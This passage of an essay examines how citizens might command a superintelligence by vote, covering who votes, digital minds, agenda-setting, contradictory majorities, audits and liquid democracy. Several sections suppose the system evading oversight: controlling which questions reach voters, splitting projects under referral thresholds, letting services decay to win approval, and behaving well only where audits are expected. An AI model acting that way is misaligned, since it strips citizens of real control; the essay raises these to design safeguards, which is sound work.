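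Suppose a hot country with 100 million voters owns a superintelligence and proposes using it to dim the sunlight reaching the Earth. This would spare hot countries deadly summers but reduce harvests in cold ones. Another five billion people of voting age live in other countries.

| Electorate | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner country | 60 million | 40 million | Passes with 60% |
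| The whole world, equal votes | 2.06 billion | 3.04 billion | Fails with 40% |
| The whole world, with supporters' stakes three times as large | 6.18 billion | 3.04 billion | Passes with 67% |

People's preferences are the same in every row, so whether the sky is dimmed depends on who votes and how much each vote counts. The last row also shows that a global vote is not automatically fairer to the people with the most to lose.

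The affected-interests principle leads almost directly to a world electorate, because a superintelligence could change prices, jobs and the military balance everywhere. Weighting by stake would include the same people but give them unequal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey already thought their principle called for some kind of world government because so many issues had worldwide consequences.

The answer is less certain under the coercion principle. If the owner country used its system to impose rules on other countries, their citizens would have a claim to vote. If its factories undersold everyone else's, foreign workers would lose their jobs without anyone coercing them. Abizadeh defines a coercive threat as communicating an intention to act, so the ability to defeat every other army may not count as one. Other governments would probably behave as if it did.

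Only Song's answer clearly keeps the electorate national. She also rejects a world state because it could become a tyranny with nowhere to escape to, it could flatten cultural differences, and each person's voice in it would be tiny. But a superintelligence weakens one of her other arguments, because if nearly every important order affected everyone, the same world electorate would vote each time and people would not have to keep arguing about who should be in it. Her fear of tyranny also applies at least as strongly to a single country whose superintelligence could overrule every other government, since that country would have the power of a world state and most of the people under it would have no vote.

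One compromise is to divide the questions among different electorates. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that electorates used to follow territory because people mostly affected their neighbours, which is no longer a safe assumption. He would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone affected from outside a state's borders could vote. For a superintelligence, national voters could decide what it does at home, while anything it did abroad would need the world's consent, through a mass vote or perhaps a global citizens' assembly. Someone would still have to decide which orders were domestic and which foreign, and therefore who could vote on them.

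Goodin would give everyone an equal vote in the higher tier because he thinks people's stakes roughly even out across a wide range of issues. But he has in mind elections for representatives who handle all those issues. Under popular command, people vote on one question at a time, so a barely affected majority can defeat people who stand to lose their homes.

The owner country probably would not agree to any of this. Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons lost much of their enthusiasm for reform once they had won the vote. Swiss men did eventually agree to let women vote, but they kept about half of the votes, while the 100 million voters in the example would keep only about 2%.

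### Children and people not yet born

Even a world electorate would normally exclude children, who make up more than a quarter of humanity and will live with the results longest. The usual reason is competence, which Arrhenius treats as a separate boundary problem in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. Age is a crude test of competence, since adults don't have to show any. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote since 2007, and some philosophers would lower the voting age as far as 12. For younger children, the demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents cast votes on their behalf. Parents might use the extra votes for what they want themselves, and adults without children would lose influence.

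People who do not exist yet cannot vote, but a trustee could speak or vote for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. A trustee with votes would be hard to hold to account, because the people represented could never complain or choose someone else. It is also unclear how many votes the trustee should have. If the number were proportional to the number of future people, the trustee could outvote the living on everything, since there may be far more people still to be born. Goodin's circle is also a worse problem here, because large decisions change who will be born.

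### Digital minds

If some digital minds (minds that run on computers) are conscious, or matter morally for another reason, they may have a claim to vote. They could also multiply much faster than people. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, under ordinary democratic principles, a digital majority would then control the government, including taxes, welfare payments and the rules of property.

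If every mind gets a vote, a single AI person in a country with a million human voters could make two million copies of itself and outvote all the humans by two to one. At first the copies would share the same memories and values, so their two million votes would express a single opinion. Checks against fake or duplicate voters would not help, because each copy would be a real mind with its own vote.

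Under popular command, the superintelligence could create new voters. A party with 51% of the vote could order it to produce ten million minds that shared the party's views, and could then win every later vote. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

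Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper suggests that a creator might have to share its own vote with its copies. Two million copies and their original would then have one vote between them, so copying would not add any votes. But the copies may go on to live quite different lives and disagree with one another, and each would have less than a two-millionth of a vote. This is hard to reconcile with their principle that two minds with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman later argue that equal status need not mean equal treatment, and that a state might limit the political power of illegally made copies to discourage people from making them.

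Another remedy is to limit how many minds anyone can create, by setting quotas or requiring a bond that covers the new minds' needs. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would accept such limits if they could have a baby every few minutes. But the state would have to enforce the limits on every computer able to run a mind, which Shulman and Bostrom accept would mean monitoring privately owned machines. A contributor to the online discussion *Ideas wanted democracy in an Em world* objects that giving each copy a vote would lead to severe restrictions on legal copying, even though many people would want to make copies for ordinary economic reasons.

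Humans could also keep the vote to themselves. This rule would be the simplest to administer, but if digital minds deserve equal consideration, a small minority would rule a huge population that had no say. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also consider designing digital minds that willingly support human rights and privileges, which might keep the peace but would mean creating voters designed to agree with the people who made them.

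Sharing a vote among copies seems the least burdensome of these remedies, because it removes the reward for copying without banning copying. However, it leaves a serious loophole, since someone who wanted more votes could have the superintelligence design millions of new minds, each different enough not to count as a copy but all certain to vote the same way. Granting a fixed number of new digital votes each year would close the loophole, but existing voters would then have to choose which minds received them.

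## Choosing the questions when there are too many to vote on

Once a country has decided who may vote, the next constraint is voters' time. If each citizen spends an hour a week on public questions, at ten minutes each, they can vote on six a week, or 312 a year. That estimate is generous, since the Swiss vote on only eight or nine national proposals a year, and about half of eligible voters skip a typical ballot.

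A superintelligence running an economy might make a million choices a second, or about 32 trillion a year. Citizens could vote on 312 of them, or roughly one in 100 billion. Even if only one in a billion deserved a vote, that would be more than 31,000 questions a year, a hundred times what people have time for. Somebody has to pick the 312, and whoever picks them holds much of the power that popular command was meant to give to citizens.

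### Tired voters and long ballots

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a self-interested voter has little reason to study politics. Economists call this rational ignorance. If the right decision on a dam is worth $2,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of settling the result, then voting correctly is worth a fiftieth of a cent to that voter, far less than ten minutes of their time.

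A small chance of changing the result is worth more to people who care about others. If the right decision is worth $2,000 to each of ten million citizens, it is worth $20 billion in total, and a one-in-ten-million chance of bringing it about is worth $2,000. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this argument in 2007 to explain why people vote. But people who care about others still have limited time to spend on voting.

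Long ballots also seem to change how people vote. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who reached the same contest after different numbers of local questions. Those who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain or to rely on a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo. They estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

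Researchers disagree about whether a question loses support because of its position on the ballot or because of the ballot's length. Matsusaka (2016), in a *Public Choice* article on ballot order, found that a low position did not reduce support in California or Texas, but voters there approved fewer propositions when the ballot was longer. Bechard, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2024), in *Voter Approval of Bond Referendums*, gave imaginary ballots to 732 people waiting at Rhode Island's motor vehicle offices. Each ballot had one, three or five proposals for public borrowing. Adding $100 million to the price of a land conservation plan lowered its support by 2.4 percentage points, while putting it on a ballot of five instead of alone lowered it by 23.5. Support for an affordable housing plan did not fall on a longer ballot, but it fell almost four points for each place the plan moved down.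 People may take more care with real money, but it is still worrying that the ballot's length affected support for the conservation plan so much more than the price did.

California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, on top of the candidates and local measures. Citizens' petitions put five of the propositions on the ballot and the legislature put on the other five, according to Miller and Nazarali's *Overview of Statewide Ballot Measures* (2024). The campaigns spent nearly $375 million, or about $23 per voter. Figures in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2024) imply that 6% to 10% of the 16.1 million voters cast no valid vote on any given proposition. These figures show little sign of voter fatigue, since slightly fewer people skipped the last proposition than the first.

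Voters skipped Proposition 34 more than any other. It concerned how certain health care providers may spend their income from prescription drugs. About 1.6 million voters cast no valid vote on it, and it passed by 257,369 votes. According to Miller and Nazarali, it was meant to limit the political spending of one organisation, the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which was backing a rent control measure on the same ballot. A voter with ten minutes could easily have missed that, since the official title does not mention the foundation.

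In a poll by PPIC, a research institute, 79% of likely voters in California said it was good that they could approve or reject new laws by referendum, though about three in four found the process too complicated. But if tired voters lean towards the status quo, that is a particular problem for popular command, because the status quo would be whatever the superintelligence was already doing.

### The sleeping sovereign

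The usual way to save voters' time is to have them vote on standing instructions and leave individual orders to somebody else. The idea is much older than AI. Richard Tuck (2016) explains in the preface to his history of the idea, *The Sleeping Sovereign*, that the title comes from a comparison Thomas Hobbes made in 1642. Hobbes thought a democracy could decide who should govern and roughly how, and then withdraw, like a king who appoints a vizier before going to sleep.

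Jean-Jacques Rousseau took up the distinction between sovereignty and government in the 1760s. He told the citizens of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy to spend their days governing as the ancients had. Tuck explains that in Rousseau's scheme, citizens would vote on the fundamental laws and leave everything else, even the decision to go to war, to a government. Few supporters of popular command would want to leave that decision to a superintelligence. Huq, in *The People Reconsidered*, recounts an early trial of such a vote in 1778, when Massachusetts voters rejected a proposed constitution by 9,972 to 2,063.

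Suppose citizens adopt two standing instructions, to keep every coastal town safe from a once-in-a-century flood and to leave the salt marshes as they are. The system must first decide what counts as a town and whether "safe" allows a foot of water in the streets, since the instructions don't specify either. Then suppose one town needs a wall across a marsh. The system must either break one instruction to follow the other or ask the voters. Before asking, it has to judge whether a single wall is important enough to use one of the year's 312 questions.

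That last judgement matters most, because voters cannot correct a decision they never hear about. Hobbes argued in *De Cive* that if the people fix dates for meeting during a ruler's term, the ruler is only their "Prime Officer", and they can dismiss him early. If they may meet only when the ruler calls them, his power is absolute, even if he has promised to call them. He compared such a people to a king who cannot wake until his deputy agrees, and who therefore "loses at once both his power, and his life". A superintelligence that decides which questions are important enough for a vote is in that deputy's position.

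Huq notes that the American people fail Hobbes's test because they cannot amend the federal constitution without the consent of Congress or the states. Levinson (2017) writes in *Wrestling with Popular Sovereignty* that most state constitutions give voters more room to act. Levinson compares the sleeping sovereign to the founder of an old family firm, whose directors hang his portrait and quote his maxims, knowing he will never walk in and overrule them. A reviewer of Tuck's book in the London Review of Books asks how anyone maintains the will of a sleeping sovereign, and points out that Britain's Conservative government timed the 2016 referendum on the European Union to manage divisions in its own party.

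Citizens could avoid some of this by holding votes on fixed dates and writing the referral rule themselves. Some Swiss cantons must vote on expensive projects. A country could likewise require a vote on any project that would cost more than a set amount, force more than a set number of people to move, or be impossible to reverse. But the superintelligence would probably estimate the cost and count the people. It could also divide a $10 billion project into a hundred projects of $100 million each, perhaps for sound engineering reasons, and never reach a $1 billion threshold.

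### What an agenda setter can get from a majority

Even when a question reaches the voters, whoever wrote it has an advantage. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out the size of that advantage in 1978. Suppose spending is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The country now spends 20, the median voter wants 50, and the agenda setter, who writes the question, wants 90. Voters can accept the setter's proposal or keep the status quo, and each voter chooses whichever is closer to what they want.

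The median voter is 30 points away from the status quo, so anything up to 30 points away on the other side is an improvement. A proposal just under 80 therefore passes, although a majority would have preferred 50. In general, if the median voter wants $m$ and the status quo $q$ is lower, the setter can pass anything below

$$2m - q$$

If the status quo were 45, the setter could get no more than 55, but if it were 0, the limit would be 100 and the setter could propose 90 and win. An agenda setter can therefore demand more when the status quo is worse. Romer and Rosenthal found signs of this in Oregon, where school boards proposed budgets and a rejected budget left the district with an amount fixed by an old formula. Boards tended to get more money where that amount was too low to keep the schools open. A superintelligence that controlled the proposals would also run the services that made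 up the status quo, so if it let the flood defences decay, voters would accept a more extreme plan for replacing them.

In the model, the agenda setter knows what the median voter wants. A superintelligence would probably guess this better than human setters, who often get it wrong. In 2024 California's governor and legislative leaders negotiated at length before cutting their list to five propositions, and voters still rejected two of them (Carnegie Endowment 2024). In 2020 voters rejected the legislature's attempt to end a ban on affirmative action (Carnegie Endowment 2024).

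With three or more options, the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose three equal groups of voters disagree about a dry plain:

- Farmers would most like a dam, then wells, then leaving the river alone.
- Townspeople would most like wells, then leaving the river alone, then a dam.
- Fishermen would most like leaving the river alone, then a dam, then wells.

A dam beats wells by two groups to one, wells beat leaving the river alone, and leaving the river alone beats a dam. Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. An agenda setter who wants the dam can first hold a vote between wells and leaving the river alone. Wells win that vote and then lose to the dam. Starting with a different pair would produce a different winner.

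In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda setter can sometimes lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes. His theorem assumes that policies differ in at least two respects, that each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to their own ideal, and that people vote honestly on two options at a time. It also assumes that every option would lose to some other option, which is nearly always true when policies differ in two or more respects.

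Suppose a country spends 50 billion on sea walls and 40 billion on irrigation. Taxpayers want 20 billion on each, coastal residents want 80 on walls and 20 on irrigation, and farmers want 50 on walls and 80 on irrigation. Each group has a third of the votes. The table gives each policy's distance from each group's ideal, so a lower number is better for that group.

| Walls and irrigation, in billions | Taxpayers | Coastal residents | Farmers | Who prefers it to the row above |
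|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 (today) | 36.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | |
| 20 and 55 | 35.0 | 69.5 | 39.1 | Taxpayers and farmers |
| 85 and 85 | 91.9 | 65.2 | 35.4 | Coastal residents and farmers |
| 100 and 60 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 53.9 | Taxpayers and coastal residents |

Three votes, each won by two to one, leave the country with a policy that every group likes less than the one it started with.

Taxpayers who saw this coming would vote against the first step, and coastal residents could block the whole plan if they were free to propose the original policy again. Cycles also do not arise when voters' views all lie along one line, such as from less spending to more, because then nothing beats the median voter's choice. That may be why real legislatures do not keep changing policy the way the theorem might suggest. A human agenda setter would also struggle to learn everyone's preferences precisely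 enough to plan the sequence of votes. A superintelligence might know them quite well, and 312 votes a year would allow a long sequence.

### When majorities contradict each other

Citizens can also give impossible instructions without anyone manipulating them. Suppose a dam must be paid for by either higher taxes or borrowing, and three voters vote on each of three standing instructions separately.

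| Voter | Build the dam | Do not raise taxes | Do not borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter's answers make sense, since Ana would borrow, Ben would raise taxes and Carla would do without the dam. But the majority orders a dam and forbids both ways of paying for it. This is a version of what philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Something like it happened in California, where voters capped property taxes in 1978 and guaranteed schools a minimum level of funding in 1988, leaving the legislature to reconcile the two.

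Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no simple change to the voting rule removes the problem. When questions are connected in this way, no rule can at once accept every consistent set of individual answers, give all voters equal weight, decide each question by the same method, using only the votes on that question, and always produce complete and consistent results.

The easiest condition to give up is that each question is decided by its own votes. Citizens could instead vote on some questions and deduce the answers to the rest. Voting first on the dam and taxes would force the country to borrow, while voting first on taxes and borrowing would rule out the dam. The agenda setter would therefore gain still more power by choosing which questions came first. Asking voters to choose between complete budgets would avoid the contradiction, but the majority preferences of Ana, Ben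 and Carla might then form a cycle. Huq takes such results, beginning with the economist Kenneth Arrow's, as a reason to doubt that a people has a single will to discover.

A superintelligence that received all three instructions could send them back or choose one to break. If it chose one, it would be deciding the budget itself, even though it could truthfully report that it had followed two of the public's three instructions.

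### Initiatives in the age of AI

Citizens can collect signatures to choose questions themselves, rather than leave the choice to officials. In California they need around 550,000 to propose an ordinary law and 875,000 for a constitutional amendment (Thomas and Salle-Widelock, 2024, *California finalizes races in 10 state propositions from spending to healthcare*). This stops the legislature from keeping a popular question off the ballot. But the advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model remains, because the sponsors write their own take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The process also favours people with money. Between 2000 and 2020, campaigns spent $4.2 billion on California's ballot measures and $1.5 billion on elections to its legislature (Matsusaka, 2025).

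In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, argues that AI could make initiatives much easier to run by drafting the law, organising the collection of signatures and tailoring arguments to each voter. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system writes a legally sound initiative for mass deportation and gathers the signatures in days, when activists would once have needed years. The initiative passes with 58% of the vote.

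That story is invented, and the real elections he opens with, such as Slovakia's in 2023 and India's in 2024, involved faked recordings and personas, not AI-drafted initiatives. His journal's summary says political players and advocacy groups already use AI to draft initiatives and gather signatures, but the article's main examples do not show that AI has yet changed which questions reach a ballot. His argument about cost is still convincing. Signature requirements keep the ballot short mainly because signatures are expensive to collect. One person can sign any number of petitions, so if collecting signatures became nearly free, hundreds of measures could qualify.

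Rationing petition signatures would limit the number of questions. If each of California's 22.6 million registered voters could sign only one petition a year, at most 41 proposals could reach 550,000 signatures. Citizens would have to decide which question mattered most to them, and a cheap campaign for one proposal would take signatures away from others. Altman recommends watermarks on AI-generated material, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms, but these would not limit the number of questions.

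### Other ways to choose the questions

A body chosen by lot could set the agenda instead, as the Council of 500 did in Athens. Its members would have no permanent job to protect and could devote far more time to it than other citizens. Five hundred people working 1,800 hours a year could do 5.4 million ten-minute reviews. If there were about 31,000 important questions a year, roughly 170 members could review each one. But the members could not find those questions among 32 trillion choices by themselves. The superintelligence would have to sort the choices first, and the members would see only what it passed on.

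Several rival drafters would weaken the agenda setter more directly. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, suppose the first drafter proposes spending 79 and a rival who wants very little spending proposes 22. The median voter wants 50, which is 29 away from the first proposal and 28 from the second, so the rival wins. The first drafter then has to offer a more moderate sum, and competition pushes both of them towards 50. Swiss voters get a mild form of this when parliament puts a counter-proposal on the same ballot as an initiative. Competition works well when the vote is on a single sum of money. With two or more dimensions, rivals can keep beating each other's proposals in a cycle, and the result depends on who makes the last offer. The drafters must also want different things, so two copies of the same superintelligence would be poor rivals.

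None of these methods reveals what the superintelligence decided without asking anyone. For that, citizens could audit a random sample of its choices. If a share $p$ of the choices should have gone to the voters, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the system wrongly kept 1% of its choices to itself, a random sample of 300 choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrongly kept one in a million, auditors would need to sample about three million for the same chance. A simple random audit can therefore detect a frequent error but will almost certainly miss a single disastrous decision. Auditors would do better to sample more heavily from choices that used a lot of land, money or energy, provided they could measure those without relying on the system.

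Audits also make better use of people's time than mass votes. If ten million citizens each gave ten minutes a year, random panels of a hundred could examine 100,000 decisions a year. A mass vote would use the same amount of time on a single question. The panels would need records that the system could not rewrite, and they would have to choose their cases after the system had acted, so that it could not behave well only in the cases it expected them to see.

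## Passing votes to other people: liquid democracy

A citizen who doesn't have time to vote on 312 questions a year could pass some of those votes to someone who does. Liquid democracy lets people do this for a single question, a whole subject or everything. Someone might vote directly on schools, leave rivers to a cousin who is a hydrologist, and leave the rest to a neighbour with sensible opinions. The cousin can pass the river votes on to a better hydrologist, and anyone in the chain can take their vote back.

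In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that election candidates could transfer the votes they had received to other candidates. In 1969 the economist James C. Miller imagined citizens voting by computer on each issue or naming a proxy for that issue, whom they could replace at any time. *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, credits Bryan Ford with defining onward delegation in 2002, which lets voters pass on the votes delegated to them.

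### How the votes are counted

The rules differ between platforms, but a typical count goes like this:

1. Citizens name delegates in advance, and the most specific choice applies. A delegate for rivers overrides a delegate for everything.
2. If a citizen votes directly, the system ignores that citizen's delegation.
3. For everyone else, the system follows the chain from delegate to delegate until it reaches somebody who voted.
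4. That person's vote has a weight of one, plus one for every citizen whose chain ended there.
5. The option with the greatest total weight wins.

Chains of delegation can form circles. Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026), in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, give an example with six voters. A names B, B names C and C names A. D and E name each other, and F names nobody. If only A and F vote, A casts three votes and F casts one, while the votes of D and E go to nobody. A circle wastes votes only when nobody in it votes. In the example, A votes in 80% of elections, B in 30% and C in 20%, so none of the three votes only 11% of the time. D and E vote less often, and neither votes 63% of the time.

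Brill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, voters who choose delegates strategically will form such circles, because like-minded people can stand in for one another. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a further safeguard where voters rank several delegates and can add a ballot of their own. That ballot counts only if the delegates fail to vote or the chain never reaches someone who votes.

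### The Condorcet jury theorem

The main danger of delegation follows from Condorcet's result that a large group is almost certain to be right if its members err independently and each is right more often than not. On a question with one right and one wrong answer, the majority of $n$ such voters (an odd number), each right with probability $p$, is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

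Suppose that 10,001 mediocre judges can either vote themselves or hand all their votes to better ones.

| Who casts the votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 10,001 citizens, each right 52% of the time | More than 99.9% |
| One delegate, right 70% of the time | 70% |
| 11 such delegates with equal weight | 92% |
| 101 such delegates with equal weight | More than 99.99% |

Each citizen who passes a vote to the single delegate picks a better judge than themselves, but together they make the group much worse at judging. Spreading the votes over 101 delegates avoids this loss, provided the delegates make their mistakes independently.

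Even a small concentration of votes can do the damage. Suppose one delegate holds 600 of the 10,001 votes (6%) and everyone else votes directly. The other 9,401 citizens will favour the right answer by about 376 votes on average, so when the delegate is wrong, those 600 votes will overturn the result about 99% of the time. Overall, the group is right only about 70% of the time. Opinion is closely divided in this example, and a larger lead would be harder to overturn.

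### When delegation helps

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, looked for a delegation rule that would sometimes clearly beat direct voting and never do noticeably worse in a large electorate. Their model favours delegation, since voters pass their votes only to acquaintances who are better judges than they are. Even so, they proved that no local rule, meaning one where each voter decides by looking only at their own acquaintances, can meet both requirements.

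The simplest example is a star-shaped network. One person in the middle is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time and knows only that person. As the group grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer. If everyone delegates to the person in the middle, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is. No voter can see how many others have also delegated.

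A cap on each delegate's weight restores the guarantee, but somebody has to run it centrally. In Kahng and colleagues' scheme, an algorithm that sees the whole network finds the voter whom the most people would trust, assigns votes to that voter up to the cap, removes that whole group from the pool and repeats. The proof requires that every voter's chance of being right stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The cap must also rise with the number of voters, $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about 4.3 for 100 million voters. This condition limits the cap's growth rate and does not set the cap at four votes, but the theorem gives no assurance about a delegate with a million votes.

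Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, think these assumptions are too pessimistic. Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that was safe on every possible network, including a star. Halpern and colleagues let anyone delegate to anyone and draw each voter's ability at random from a continuous distribution. They then prove that delegation very probably meets both requirements under any of three patterns of behaviour:

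- Voters delegate with a fixed probability, and always to a randomly chosen better judge.
- Weaker judges delegate more often, but choose their delegates at random.
- Voters delegate with a fixed probability and lean towards better judges.

In all three patterns, the top delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about how people choose delegates, which mathematics cannot settle. None of the three patterns includes voters who choose a delegate because that person is already popular, which is how celebrities gain followers.

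Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, suggest asking each delegator to name two acceptable delegates and letting a central program pick one, to limit how many votes any one person can hold. Their theorem covers a system that people join one at a time, each delegating with a fixed probability to a random earlier member. If half of them delegate and each names one person, the first of a million members can expect to end up with about 1,100 votes. If each delegator names two people, the most votes anyone holds is very probably $\log_2 \log n$ plus a constant, where $n$ is the number of members. The first term is about 4 for a million members.

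They also ran simulations with up to 5,000 people. Naming two delegates still helped when people chose delegates roughly in proportion to their popularity. When the chance of being chosen grew with the square of popularity, one person got nearly all the votes, and 99% of delegators had named the same person for both choices. Gölz and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. It might be more realistic in a country where everyone follows the same few broadcasters.

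Spreading votes equally among delegates does not protect against mistakes the delegates share. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose delegates before a public report appears. Suppose the report is equally likely to be honest or misleading. Ordinary citizens are right 55% of the time either way, while a thousand experts are right 95% of the time after an honest report and 45% after a misleading one. The experts are better on average, at 70%. But if everyone delegates to them, the majority will almost always be wrong after a misleading report, whereas a large electorate voting directly would almost always be right.

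Gilbert and colleagues prove that choosing delegates by their average ability can do harm in this way. Their most cautious remedy is to delegate only to people who would be better judges no matter which report appeared. Under popular command, the superintelligence would probably write the report, and the experts would be most likely to read it.

### What people do with delegated votes

The best-known test took place in the German Pirate Party, a small party that campaigned for looser copyright law and open government. It adopted a platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010 to find out its members' opinions. One linguistics professor, who held no party office, collected so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree", according to *Der Spiegel*.

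*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which covered 13,836 users, 6,517 proposals, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations. Only 38 people ever held more than 100 delegations, and the inequality between delegates grew over time. When Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same, so delegations changed about one result in seven.

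These super-voters, as the party's members called them, were fairly restrained. When they had enough votes to decide a result, they reversed it only about a third of the time, and they sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did. Kling and colleagues attribute this to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the risk of immediately losing delegations. The first explanation looks weak, since delegates and the people who chose them had agreed on only 61% of earlier votes, compared with 51% for two random members. Kling and colleagues also warn that there is no reason to expect the restraint to last. The party was using the platform to survey opinion, so super-voters had little to gain from abusing their position.

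The stakes are higher in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, online groups whose members vote on how to run a crypto project. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki (2024) studied 18 of them, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, members had delegated 17% of the voting tokens, and the delegations clustered on the most popular delegates. People with few tokens were more likely to delegate, and active voters received more delegations, which suggests that delegators chose with some care. Online hubs that helped members find delegates increased both delegation and voting. But many delegates did not vote. DAOs also allot votes by token rather than by person, so a rich member can dominate without any delegation.

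*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) finds a danger of over-delegation in both theory and evidence. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments by Alessandra Casella and her co-authors, reported in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022). In the first experiment, groups of 5 or 15 people tried to pick the correct answer from two options. One person in five was a known expert whose private clue was right 70% of the time. The others' clues were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and each of them knew how accurate their own clue was.

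In theory, a little delegation should help. A group of five does best when about 21% of the non-experts delegate, those with the worst clues. It is then right 73.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everyone votes and 70% if everyone delegates. The participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Delegation did worse than having everyone vote in three of four comparisons, though the differences were not statistically significant. But in 100,000 simulated replays of the data, when the two methods gave different answers, having everyone vote was right more than two-thirds of the time.

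The second experiment replaced the stated odds with a task in which people watched a cloud of dots for one second and judged which way it was moving. They again delegated too much, and delegation again did worse than having everyone vote. Mooers and colleagues suggest that people compare their 55% with the expert's 70% and forget that everyone else is making the same comparison. In both experiments, letting people abstain worked better than letting them delegate.

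Adam Berinsky and colleagues, a group that includes most of the people who wrote the 2021 defence, published less discouraging results in 2025 from tests in which people who knew one another answered general knowledge questions. Mooers and colleagues report that votes tended to go to better-informed members without becoming concentrated in a few hands. But the groups did not give significantly more correct answers than they would have by voting directly, and there were few data points. Delegation may well work better among acquaintances than among strangers, and if so, we shouldn't expect its benefits in a country of 100 million.

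### From inattention to capture

A wrong answer about a dam does limited damage, but concentrated votes could also let a few delegates take permanent command of the superintelligence. Suppose it has 100 million principals. On an ordinary question, 40 million vote directly and 60 million leave it to delegates. Over ten years, three popular delegates have collected 40 million of those delegations, mostly from people who have forgotten making them.

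The three then propose a dull-sounding change to the voting rules. Under it, citizens could withdraw a delegation only in person at a government office, and only delegates with more than a million votes could put questions on the ballot. The three already hold 40 million votes, so they need just over 10 million of the remaining 60 million to pass it. Once it passes, the superintelligence applies the new rules immediately. If the offices can serve 10,000 people a day, the 40 million will need eleven years to get their votes back, and the three can close the offices long before then.

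Defenders of liquid democracy usually answer that people can take their votes back. Grossi and Nitsche argue in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) that a delegate's power grows more slowly than the number of votes they hold, partly because delegators can withdraw those votes. This is plausible while delegates care about keeping the votes they hold for next time, but it fails when one vote can abolish the right to withdraw. Gölz and colleagues make a similar point about bribery, warning that a super-voter could do serious damage before delegators reacted.

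This can happen without the delegates planning it. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) points out that delegation allows kinds of manipulation and bribery that direct voting does not. Anyone who wanted control of the superintelligence would have to bribe, threaten or persuade three delegates instead of tens of millions of voters.

### Caps, expiry dates, notice and public records

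With a cap of 10,000 votes per delegate, the plotters would need 4,000 delegates to control 40 million votes, and 4,000 people would struggle to keep a secret. Gölz and colleagues doubt that caps work, because people can copy a favourite delegate's ballot outside the system, which hides the concentration without reducing it. But copying takes some effort at every vote, so people who had stopped paying attention would not do it unless software did it for them. A more serious weakness is that one organisation could recruit 4,000 loyal delegates and tell them how to vote.

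Expiry dates remove delegations that people have forgotten about. Suppose every delegation lapses after a year and only a third of delegators renew. If the others don't vote at all, the three delegates drop from 40 million votes to about 13 million, and the total cast drops to 60 million. They would then need about 36% of everyone else's votes for a majority, up from 17%. Expiry makes capture harder but doesn't prevent it, and the protection disappears if people renew with one click, without thinking.

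A notice period gives people a chance to stop the decisive vote. If delegates had to announce their votes two weeks ahead, delegators who disagreed could vote for themselves. With 312 votes a year, however, citizens would get six warnings a week and would soon ignore them. It would be better to warn them only when a handful of delegates could decide the result or when the vote concerned the voting rules. Notice would also let people respond to new information, which matters in the situation that Gilbert and colleagues describe. An audit published during those two weeks could help voters avoid a bad decision, but they could also reject a good proposal because of a misleading report.

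Public records would show how each delegate had voted and how much weight they carried. The Association for Interactive Democracy's *New Research on Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a way to measure how influence spreads through a network of delegations, which could help citizens notice early if power is concentrating in a few delegates. Public records probably did restrain the Pirate Party's super-voters. But a delegate who intends to seize power in a single vote can keep a clean record until then. Public records also let a briber check that a delegate voted as agreed.

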